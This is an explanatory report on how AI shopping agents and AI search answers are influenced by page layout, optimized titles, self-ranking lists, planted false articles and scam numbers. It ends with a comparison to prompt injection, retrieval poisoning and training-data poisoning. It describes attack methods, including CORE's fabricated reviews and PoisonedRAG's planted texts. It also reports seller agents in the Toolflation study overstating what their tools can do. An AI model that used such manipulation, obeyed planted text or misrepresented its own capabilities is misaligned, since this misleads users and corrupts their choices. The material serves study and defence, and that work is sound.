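Most of the evidence on agents as buyers comes from simulated shops, because agents don't yet complete many purchases. According to the State of AI Report, Salesforce attributed $262 billion of online holiday sales, about 20% of the global total, to the influence of AI and agents, but purchases completed by an agent were "still a sliver of transactions".

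### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They copied the products from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toilet paper and washing machines. The agent is given a screenshot and told to choose something that would suit a typical person, and it puts one product in the basket.

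For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly added "Sponsored" labels, "Overall Pick" labels (an endorsement by the shop) and notices that only a few were left. Because the labels were random, the quality of the products that carried them can't explain their effect on sales. The main tests, in August and September 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

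To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. It gives each product *j* a score *U*, and the chance that the agent buys the product is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all eight products. A change that adds *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 and so multiplies the odds by 2.9. If the agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. The label raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance. The table applies the same calculation to the study's other estimates, always starting from 10%.

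| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price lower by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

Buyers have good reason to consider a product's rating and price, but not its row on the page. Yet for two of the three models, being in the top row increased a product's chance of being chosen far more than a 10% discount did. An advertisement may therefore pay for itself even though the "Sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose a product, because advertisers usually also get a better position.

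GPT-4.1 also favored the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position made no clear difference for those two models and only weakened the effect for Gemini. The bias persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so it didn't come from how they read images.

When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always picked it. In some such failures, the models noticed the better offer but dismissed it, for instance as a display error.

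Vendors soon turned these results into advice. Bazaarvoice, which sells software for customer reviews, told its readers that a 0.1-point rise in rating helped a product as much as a 67% price cut. This misreads the study, which found that with GPT-4.1 a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 points could raise the price by 67% and the product would remain equally attractive. Reversing a rise from $100 to $167 takes a 40% cut, so the effect is smaller than Bazaarvoice claimed but still large for a tenth of a star.

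Sellers who tune their listings to one model may have to start again when it changes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced its preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. The directions of the other effects have been more stable. In a later poster on the project, which names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that agents still avoid sponsored products and favor endorsed, cheaper and better-rated ones, but they give no effect sizes for the newer models.

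### What a rewritten title is worth

In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues simulated a seller changing a product's title in response to what agents bought. They recorded each agent's purchases in 200 trials per category, then picked one product at random and showed GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and every competitor's sales. They asked GPT-4.1 to suggest a new title without inventing features or adding spurious keywords. They then changed only that title and repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles.

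The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new title made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of category and model, while gains in the rest ranged from 9 to almost 24 points. The averages are rough because the study tested a new title on only one product per category, and Claude's is barely distinguishable from zero.

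Suppose a shop sells eight equivalent lamps at the same price, and agents buy 1,000 of them. With equivalent titles and shuffled positions, each lamp sells 125. Then the maker of one lamp rewrites its title. If that lamp gains 5.64 percentage points, the average the study found with GPT-4.1, its share rises from 12.5% to 18.14%, or about 181 sales. The other seven split the rest equally, at about 117 each.

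| Gain in A's share | Lamp A sells | Lamp B sells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 125 |
| 2.69 points (average, Claude Sonnet 4) | 152 | 121 |
| 4.83 points (average, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 173 | 118 |
| 5.64 points (average, GPT-4.1) | 181 | 117 |
| 21.8 points (GPT-4.1's largest gain, a mousepad) | 343 | 94 |

Using the GPT-4.1 average, A sells 56 more lamps. At a profit of $10 a lamp, A earns $560 more from one new title. Given the uncertainty in the study's estimate alone, the extra sales could be anywhere from about 30 to 80.

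As with other forms of optimization, rivals can erase the gain by improving their own titles. The new title multiplies A's odds by 1.55. If B's maker finds an equally effective title, the logit model predicts that A and B will each sell 170, at the expense of the other six. If all eight makers do so, each will sell 125 again.

Buyers lose nothing in this example as long as the lamps and prices stay the same, but A's maker could use its advantage to charge more. Given the new title's effect and GPT-4.1's sensitivity to price, the maker could raise A's price by about 31%, to $26, and still sell 125 lamps. A user who had left the choice to the agent would then pay $6 more for a lamp no better than the others. The estimate is rough because it combines results from two experiments and assumes that the price response would be the same for these lamps.

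A seller needs a fair amount of traffic to learn which titles work. It would have to observe about 640 agents' choices with each title to reliably detect a rise from 12.5% to 18%, but only about 60 to detect a gain as large as the mousepad's. Small shops may therefore detect only the exceptionally large gains, which are also the ones most worth copying.

### Etsy listings before and after ChatGPT

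Real sellers may already have adapted to shopping agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of this on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. In behavioral economics, a nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that shifts people's decisions without removing options or noticeably changing the costs. Putting healthy food at eye level is one example. A mecha-nudge is a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. The definition depends on the effect, so a seller can produce a mecha-nudge by accident.

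To measure the effect, the two Chicago researchers asked how well a model could predict an agent's decision from a listing. They had GPT-5-mini mark listings "select" or "pass" and balanced the sample so that half fell into each group. They then trained one model to predict the decision from the listing's text, and another to predict it without seeing the text. The information in a listing that a machine can use is

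log₂ *p*(decision | listing) − log₂ *p*(decision | no listing),

where *p* is the probability that each model gives to the decision GPT-5-mini actually made. Without the text, the best available guess is 0.5. If the model that reads the listing gives the actual decision a probability of 0.9, the listing is worth log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.85 bits. A perfect prediction is worth 1 bit, and a listing that misleads the model scores below zero.

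This depends on the reader, unlike information in the ordinary sense. An encrypted listing contains everything the original did, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use any of it.

The sample came from over six million listings online in November 2025. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits, and later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the largest possible increase. This is like going from 78% to 86% confidence in the right decision. The measure jumped just after the release, declined over the next year, and climbed again from late 2024, when ChatGPT gained the ability to search live pages.

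Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations for the increase. When they had GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings without changing the facts, the score rose by only 0.018 bits, so AI-assisted writing alone probably doesn't explain it. The score didn't change for descriptions of medicines, which follow fixed templates, or for Etsy categories such as art, where buyers tend to dislike signs of AI. Participants in a separate study found the newer listings about as informative as the older ones, and the difference of 0.015 bits could be due to chance.

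However, a listing scores highly whether the model reliably buys the product or reliably rejects it. "Scarce" and "junk" both made decisions more predictable, though sellers presumably don't use "junk" to attract agents. Among the newer listings, an extra bit was associated with 82% more customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales, but only 15.5% more after the researchers adjusted for differences between sellers and the age of the listing. At the lower rate, the average rise of 0.143 bits would correspond to about 2% more reviews.

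The design can show that listings changed in a way that suits AI readers, but not that sellers intended this. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* reports that sellers' forums were full of discussion about optimizing for automation, so some sellers probably did it deliberately. Others may have ended up with the same text by copying a successful shop or asking a chatbot what human buyers would like.

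The comparison over time also has a weakness, because the older listings had survived for at least three years and the newer ones may come from different sellers with different goods. The researchers accounted for price, ratings and reviews, but not for every possible difference. The edit histories of individual listings would give stronger evidence about sellers' intentions. So would an experiment that told a random half of sellers that agents read their pages, then compared what the two halves wrote next.

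### Searching for the text that wins

CORE, the method that did so well in the live-web test of November 2026, produces text with an obvious purpose. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed it to work without access to the model's inner workings.

The tests used ProductBench, a dataset with 15 categories of 200 products, each paired with the top ten results from an Amazon search. The promoted product always started in last place. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 largely kept the order they were given, so the last product never reached the top five without added text. With the best kind of added text, it came first in 80% of cases on average and reached the top five in 91%.

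That is a far larger effect than the title changes had, and differences between the two experiments help explain it. CORE can make many attempts, whereas Allouah and colleagues allowed one. CORE also adds whole arguments for the product, and its text doesn't have to be true. Some of it imitates reviews by customers who bought the product and compared it with others. These reviews score almost as well as ordinary product descriptions on a standard measure of fluency, so a filter that looks for strange text would probably miss them.

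Jin and colleagues present their work partly as a way to help small businesses, whose products a model may overlook just because they come last in a list. That concern is fair, since a product's position isn't a reason to reject it. But large companies can use CORE just as easily, and a product listed last may deserve that position.

The work also shows how close research on manipulation is to marketing. The paper calls its setting a "threat model", security researchers' term for an attacker's aims and abilities. But the University of Illinois lab's project page describes CORE as a way to improve visibility, and links to a commercial GEO platform built from the lab's research.

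### Informing an agent and exploiting it

Some of these techniques help the user by informing the agent of a true fact relevant to the request, such as a lamp's height when the user has a low shelf. Wording exploits the agent when it leads to a sale without giving a careful reader any better reason to buy. It can do this through a false claim, or through a phrase or position that happens to sway the model.

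The mousepad's 21.8-point gain is hard to interpret. The old title already gave its material, size and color, and described it as non-slip and waterproof. The new title put those facts in a tidier order and added the word "Large", which a reader could have worked out from the dimensions. A careful reader would learn nothing new from it, which suggests a bias. But the old title may have been so cluttered that GPT-4.1 failed to use the facts in it, and the new one may have made them easier to use. The same edit gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini, a difference that could be chance.

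The Etsy measure can't settle such cases either, because a listing becomes more predictive whether the seller adds its dimensions or an empty phrase that the model rewards.

An experiment could separate the effects of facts and style by varying them independently. A researcher would write four descriptions of one product, with or without a useful fact and in plain or promotional language. The researcher would then show each description to an agent many times, alongside the same rival products in shuffled positions. The agent's purchases might look like these invented results.

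| | Plain wording | Promotional wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the fact** | 12% | 18% |
| **With the fact** | 20% | 26% |

Here the fact adds 8 points and the promotional style adds 6. That doesn't prove that the agent used the fact sensibly, because it might just reward longer descriptions. So the researcher would also change the user's request. "Waterproof" should help sell a mat to someone who wants it for a workshop with a leaking roof, and make little difference to someone who will keep it in a dry office. If it helps equally with both, the agent is responding to the word regardless of what the user needs. The researcher could also add an unfavorable fact, such as "not waterproof", which should reduce sales to the workshop user. If those sales rise instead, the agent is rewarding extra detail even when it counts against the product.

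*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) uses a similar approach for prices. It shows an AI buyer the same total cost in different formats, such as one total or a lower price plus a charge, and measures the effects on both the seller and the consumer. Since the cost is the same in each format, it can't explain a difference in what the buyer chooses. Such biases may be stronger in agents than in people. Frey and Ethayarajh cite work including Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, as evidence that nudges designed for people influence agents more.

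*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether wording helps or harms the buyer. It studied a market in which agents choose data tools, which are programs that collect information from Amazon or Instagram. The researchers first ran ten real tools for each site on 360 questions, so they knew which tool could answer which question. The buyer agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only short descriptions of the tools. Seller agents rewrote those descriptions over 19 rounds. They were told only to get their tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration.

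Sellers running on each of the five models tested began to claim more than their tools delivered. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild, and buyers in 11 of 16 markets answered more questions at the end than at the start. Longer lists of what a tool could return helped buyers choose between capable tools, although the best tool often lost customers to other good ones.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half the claims in a description went beyond the evidence the seller had been given about its tool. The sellers also copied one another until their descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then mostly chose the first tool listed. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. A database of sellers' contact details, which could answer none of the questions, won customers in rounds when its description presented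 it as a tool for collecting product data.

In a shorter rerun, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when one added sentence asked them to claim only what their tools returned. Telling them that revenue depended entirely on being selected made the exaggeration worse. A vendor with a weak tool has little reason to ask for accuracy, because no buyer chose the weak tools when they had their original descriptions.

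## Documented cases of AI systems misled by optimized pages

When an AI system gives a wrong answer, a web page may have misled it, or the model may have made the answer up. The evidence that a page was responsible varies across published cases. It is strong when the answer repeats details found only on that page or copies of it. It is moderate when the system cites the page but might have given the same answer without it, or when the answer is clearly false but nobody has found its source. It is weak when someone has published pages to influence AI systems but nobody has shown an answer that used them.

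Citations are of limited help in checking AI answers, because a cited page is not always where the answer came from. Ray's *The AI Slop Loop* describes a New York Times test in which 91% of Google's AI Overviews were accurate. But with Gemini 3, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% with Gemini 2.

### Companies that rank themselves first

ChatGPT's recommendation of Shopify, which cited Shopify's own rankings, is a moderate case. The Atlantic counted nearly 300 similar lists from ClickUp, which makes project-management software, and at least six from the design platform Figma. A Figma spokesperson defended the company's lists as "one way we help people understand what Figma does" and how it compares with other tools. Shopify declined to comment, and ClickUp did not respond.

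Figma's defence is reasonable for a person who reads the list on Figma's own site and can see who wrote it. But if a company puts itself first whether or not it is the best choice, its first place is no evidence of whether it is, and 60 such rankings add nothing. The defence works better for the lower places, which can still be informative because the company has less reason to favor one rival over another, though it may leave out the strongest ones.

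It could therefore be sensible for an AI system to cite a company's list but recommend a rival from it. *Self-Promotional Content Works* (Makosiewicz, 2026) reports this outcome from four months of data collected by Ahrefs, which sells SEO and AI-visibility tools. Ray noticed the same split between citation and recommendation at Google.

Industry counts suggest that AI systems cite these lists often, but the firms that publish the counts usually sell marketing services. An October 2026 study by Minuttia and Convex Works, covering Google Search and five AI products, found that 34–47% of the cited listicles were self-promotional, depending on the platform. That share ranged from 12% to 76% across software categories. Of the self-promotional listicles, 87% ranked the vendor first. ChatGPT also seems to seek out sellers' pages. When it limited a search to one site, it chose a vendor's own site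 92% of the time.

*The listicle window is closing in AI search*, an earlier count by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that ChatGPT's citations of listicles fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026. The October figures suggest that such lists remained common despite the drop.

It is harder to tell how much a brand gains by publishing a list that ranks itself. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of 10,000 cited pages by Scrunch, which sells generative engine optimization (GEO) services. AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited its own list, compared with 19% otherwise. They recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 4%. Even if the lists caused the whole difference, they would add three recommendations per 100 answers. Some of the difference probably has another cause, because a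 question about a particular brand makes an AI system more likely both to find that brand's list and to name the brand.

A bad recommendation matters more in health and finance than in office software. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* lists examples found by Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC. One brand of cannabis gummies got an AI system to describe its products as "free from side effects", which is false. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts came directly from press releases. Gizmodo doesn't identify anyone who bought something because of these answers, so any harm from them is undocumented.

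### A Google update that never happened

The clearest case without an attacker comes from 2025, when Ray, an SEO consultant, asked Perplexity for the latest news in her field. It told her about a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking, which supposedly put more weight on expertise. Google had made no such update. It had stopped naming its core updates years earlier, and "Perspectives" was already the name of one of its search features. Perplexity's two sources were posts on SEO agencies' blogs that Ray identified as AI-generated.

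The agencies presumably publish such posts to attract clients, and they had nothing to gain from Perplexity reporting this update as real. Ray's theory is that an AI tool invented the update in one article and that other sites' automated systems then copied it, until the claim had several sources. She hasn't traced the copies back to the original article. But the evidence linking the posts to the answer is strong, because Perplexity cited pages that described the same fictitious event.

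After Ray complained publicly, Perplexity's chief executive alerted his head of search. Ray says ChatGPT and Google's AI products were still describing the update months later, although a model appeared to identify it as fictitious when she questioned it further. She doesn't report any direct harm from this error, but in a separate incident a client sent her incorrect advice from an AI-generated post on another agency's blog.

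Newer models may do better. When Ray asked about Google's real March 2026 update, the paid GPT-5.4 model limited some of its searches to the pages of two recognized experts. She found the free model, GPT-5.3, less reliable. While Google was still releasing the update, several AI-generated articles announced its "winners and losers" without naming any sites.

### Sellers who pose as ordinary users

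*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, accused sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy of secretly posting there to influence chatbots. Unlike a post on a company's own blog, such posts would not show who wrote them. Some companies market these peptides for unapproved uses or sell them in a grey market.

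The moderators banned new posts about both subjects because of the covert advertising, a surge of interest in peptides, and a flood of AI-generated posts. The ban also prevents honest users from starting discussions about these treatments on the forum.

The evidence that this changed any AI answer is weak. The moderators' statement is good evidence of what they saw on their forum, but they can't see what ChatGPT retrieves. But the plan is at least feasible, since Cornell Tech researchers have shown in tests that a very short comment can change what an agent tells its user.

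The sellers' choice of Reddit makes sense given which sites AI systems cite. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search products in March 2026. Reddit was the most-cited site on both Grok and Google's AI search. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of each product's ten most-cited sites. Reddit was one of the harder sites to post on, because its forums delete many posts and often require new accounts to earn a reputation first. Most of the other sites the Fudan University team tested were easier, and 15 of 22 had low or moderate barriers to both opening an account and posting.

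Liu and colleagues also paid a Chinese GEO vendor $14 to promote PedoSAT, a fictitious scientific imaging technique, after checking that neither AI products nor ordinary search engines had any information about it. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated products. An hour later, Doubao, an assistant made by ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from it.

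This is strong evidence that the vendor's posts shaped Doubao's answer, but it comes from one purchase of the vendor's cheapest option, on a subject with no competition. The vendor knew only that its clients were researchers who wanted more visibility. It could have believed everything it published, in which case it was doing ordinary paid promotion, even though its clients had made up the facts.

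### Hot dogs, paperweights and a false disease

Ray and Germain both planted false articles to test how easily AI systems would repeat them. In January 2026, Ray published an AI-generated post about a Google update that had never happened. The post claimed that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real and repeated the pizza detail, which appeared only on her site. It also connected the detail to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the post when she learned that other sites were spreading it.

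Her blog had an established reputation, so Germain tried the same thing on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He published a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put himself first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist. He also listed some fictitious reporters and real ones who had agreed to be included. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo, Gemini copied his text almost word for word.

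Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo points out that Claude may have been more discerning or may just have been slower to find the page, and one reporter's trial isn't enough to tell which.

The evidence is strong and includes some outside confirmation. Germain had also published a ranking of hula-hooping traffic police officers, all of whom he had invented. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for the topic on her own device, and AI Overviews described two of the officers.

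Google told the BBC that data voids can produce poor results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. Germain says OpenAI also told him it knew about the problem and was working on it. Gizmodo later found that Google's answer was that no technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical list of other journalists and, when asked for real information, called Germain's title misinformation.

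In late 2025, Makosiewicz ran a test for Ahrefs using a fictitious company, Xarumei, that made luxury paperweights costing thousands of dollars. According to I Love SEO's *How AI broke search trust*, he built its website in about an hour with AI tools. At first, the AI systems had little information besides that site. According to Soler's *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly, while Perplexity got about 40% wrong and confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Gemini often did not treat the company as real.

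Ahrefs then planted conflicting stories elsewhere. A fake question-and-answer session on Reddit described a founder named Robert Martinez, a Seattle workshop with 11 artisans and a pricing error that cut a $36,000 paperweight to $199. Another planted source first debunked some of the false claims to make its own claims seem credible. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that Ahrefs considered Perplexity and Grok "fully manipulated" because they repeated the false founder, cities and prices.

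The main criticism of this test is that Xarumei has no real history. Its official website was as fictitious as the Reddit thread, so a model that relied on the thread used one invented story instead of another. A real company would have customers, business records and news coverage that a model could check. The first stage also included leading questions, such as why everyone was praising Xarumei, which test whether a model goes along with its user as well as how it judges sources. Ahrefs showed that some systems will build an answer from whatever detailed text they find, but not that a rival could as easily rewrite the history of an established brand.

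In a similar test, described in Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, the researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by rubbing your eyes after too much screen time. Her team published a blog post and two bogus papers about it. Chatbots presented the disease as real, even though one of the papers contained the statement "this entire paper is made up".

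### Why an invented topic is easier to capture

All these tests used data voids, where a planted page is more likely to be read because it has few competitors. Suppose a system reads ten pages, chosen at random from those that match a question. If ten or fewer match, it always reads the planted one. If 100 match, it reads the planted page 10% of the time, and if 1,000 match, only 1% of the time. Real systems don't choose at random, so a well-optimized page will be read more often than this. But even when it is read, the other nine pages may contradict it.

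Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of topic in April 2026. They published articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject, each on the same nine sites, and questioned ten AI search products every day for a week. The last two columns count only answers given on or after the day a product first cited the articles.

| Topic | Products that cited the articles | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated planted details |
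|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These percentages leave out products that never cited the articles. Across all 1,004 answers from the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

A new name was not enough for the invented product to dominate the answer. Liu and colleagues asked whether the product suited a particular use, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. Such questions bring in rival products, which have pages of their own. This may explain why the details appeared so seldom, but the three topics differed in several ways at once, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause.

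Where a page is published also matters. In another test, the researchers published matched articles about obscure places on sites that AI products often cite and on sites they rarely or never cite. The often-cited site produced the first result for all five topics. On the others, the best case took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site were not cited within a week. Ray and Germain needed only one post each on their personal sites, which were presumably older and better known to search engines. This fits Guerra and colleagues' finding that pages on an old domain did much better than pages on new ones.

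The first person to make a claim about an invented topic also has the easiest time. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own hot-dog ranking with herself in first place, but the AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was because several other pages, including his own BBC article, had by then repeated his claim. The BBC article said the claim was false, so debunking it may have helped keep Germain in first place.

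An AI system can keep citing a page after it has been deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao continued to cite the ones about the invented concept until the test ended four days later.

### False customer-service numbers and a drained wallet

The best-documented financial losses come from fraud. In 2025, Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas real estate broker, wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, he searched Google for the cruise line's 24-hour customer service number, and the AI Overview gave him one that belonged to scammers. The person who answered knew the company's shuttle prices and pickup points in Venice and offered to waive a fee. Jacobs reports in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that fraudulent charges appeared on Rivlin's credit card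 within 24 hours.

Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* quotes an explanation of how such scams typically work. Scammers post their own number on review sites and message boards as a well-known company's, until search engines treat the repetition as evidence. This is probably how the number reached Rivlin, but none of these accounts identifies the page that the AI Overview used. The evidence that such posts misled the AI Overview is therefore moderate, though the false number and the charges are well documented.

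A second case concerns Swiggy, an Indian delivery company that says it has no official customer care phone line. A customer of its grocery service called a number from an AI Overview, and the supposed agent asked them to share their phone screen and accept a payment request. The customer ended the call and apparently lost nothing. Techedt (2025) found that Google's AI Mode also listed several numbers for Swiggy. One was for businesses that want to join the service, and two appeared in no official directory. Techedt also mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for Swiggy's call center. He may have clicked an ordinary search result, so his loss does not count as an AI case.

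These scammers meant to rob people, but not necessarily to mislead an AI system. The trick is years older than AI Overviews, and some of the posts may have been written for Google's ordinary results. The AI system made the trick more convincing by presenting the number as an answer without showing the message board it came from.

Code can carry the same risk. In November 2024, a developer reported on X that he had lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after asking ChatGPT for help with a trading bot. The code it gave him sent his wallet's secret key to a fraudulent website. It is unclear whether ChatGPT found the site's address through a search or had learned it in training, so the evidence that an unreliable page caused the loss is moderate at best.

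### How many agents have acted on an optimized page

In every case with a financial loss, a person took the last step. Rivlin made the phone call, and the developer ran the code. Outside tests, there appear to be no well-documented cases of an agent itself buying a product, paying a scammer or installing software because of an optimized page.

| Case | Publisher's purpose | Evidence that the pages shaped the answer | Documented harm |
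|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify's lists | Sales | Moderate | None |
| Invented "Perspective" update | Probably to attract clients | Strong | None |
| Peptide posts on Reddit | Sales in disguise | Weak | Users lost a place to discuss the subject |
| Hot-dog ranking | Demonstration | Strong | None |
| PedoSAT posts | Paid promotion, bought as a test | Strong | None |
| Royal Caribbean number | Fraud | Moderate | Fraudulent card charges |
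| Trading-bot code | Fraud | Moderate at best | About $2,500 |

The cases with the strongest evidence tend to be the least harmful. An experimenter can plant a false claim about a subject nobody else writes about, so the source of the AI's answer is obvious and the claim hurts no one. A fraud victim can look for the source only after discovering the loss, and by then the AI's answer may have changed and the scammer may have deleted the page.

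The lack of documented cases involving agents is weak evidence that they are safe. Agents have completed few purchases so far, and the companies that run them hold the records of which pages they read. To show that an optimized page caused a bad purchase, an investigator would need those records and would have to rerun the task without the page.

### What the cases leave out

Journalists and marketers publish their successes far more often than their failures. Suppose 1,000 people try to plant a claim in an AI answer and 5% succeed. If half of the 50 who succeed write about it, but only 1% of the 950 who fail do, there will be 25 reports of success and about ten of failure. A reader of those reports would conclude that the trick works about 72% of the time. Notopoulos's failed attempt became known mainly because she was responding to a famous success.

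Experiments that report every attempt avoid this problem. Besides their main test, Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics, and AI products picked up nine of them. In the main test, DeepSeek cited none of the researchers' articles. But these figures cover only the topics and products the researchers chose, at one point in time, so they are weak evidence of how often optimized pages mislead people who ask ordinary questions.

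Incident databases can't supply that rate either. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that collects news reports and summarizes them with AI. One record, OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), covers Germain's test, in which he deliberately caused the error. At least two records, dated one day apart, cover scam phone numbers, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) and OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025). The second also reports that scammers exploited OpenAI's systems. Both probably draw on the same news coverage, so counting the records could count the same victims twice.

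Cases in which marketing misleads an AI system are probably underreported. Someone who buys a mediocre office chair on an AI system's advice may never realize there is anything to report, unlike someone who loses money to a false phone number, who soon finds out.

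## Comparison with deliberate poisoning and prompt injection

The fraudsters who posted false phone numbers may never have thought about AI systems. Security researchers study attackers who deliberately place text where a model will read it, to make the model work against its user. The three main methods are prompt injection, retrieval poisoning and training-data poisoning.

### Attacks that work through text

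Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for commands that reach a model inside a web page, email or document rather than from its user. The researchers showed that Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, would follow text that human visitors to a page could not see. They expected attackers to use such commands for fraud and data theft, but also mentioned undisclosed advertising. They listed SEO as one way to get a poisoned page in front of the model.

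In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants false statements rather than commands in the collection that a system searches, and the model repeats them as it would any other information. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for success. The system must retrieve the planted text for the chosen question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. They wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. When they added five such texts per question to a database of about 2.7 million texts, models of that time gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one test set. A company that wants a recommendation has to meet the same two conditions, but it can't add its page directly to the database as the researchers did. The page must first get past a search engine's spam filters and outrank competitors' pages.

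Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in two large training collections by spending $60 on lapsed domains that the collections still pointed to. Spammers buy lapsed domains too, for their old links. The researchers also estimated that well-timed edits could put false text into 6.5% of the Wikipedia articles in the copies that developers download. Marketing text also gets into training data, but it needs no such tactics because developers already collect much of the open web.

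Injected prompts are rare on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known English phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000 addresses. Dong and colleagues estimated that one in 24 search results came from content farms. The gap is very large, although one rate is a share of web addresses and the other a share of search results, and the phrase search misses other injections.

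Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, including those from two smaller data sources, and many were not aimed at users. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, for instance by making them output random numbers, and about a quarter were meant to protect a site's content from reuse. Only 1,040 promoted a product or a piece of content, and 13 were meant to steal data. In tests of 100 of the prompts, closed commercial models followed them in 0.6% of trials, while small open models that received the page as plain text followed them in 8%.

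The table compares the three methods with commercial optimization.

| | Commercial optimization | Prompt injection | Retrieval poisoning | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | To be cited or chosen | To make the model obey someone other than its user | To make the model give a chosen false answer | To change the model's behavior |
| **Payload** | Favorable claims, true or false | A command | False claims presented as evidence | Planted training examples |
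| **Who pays** | The seller or its advertisers | The attacker, who may be a seller | The attacker, who may be a seller | The attacker |
| **Scale** | 466,357 articles in one Chinese network | About one page in 124,000 | Five texts per question in a test | 0.01% of a collection for $60, by one estimate |
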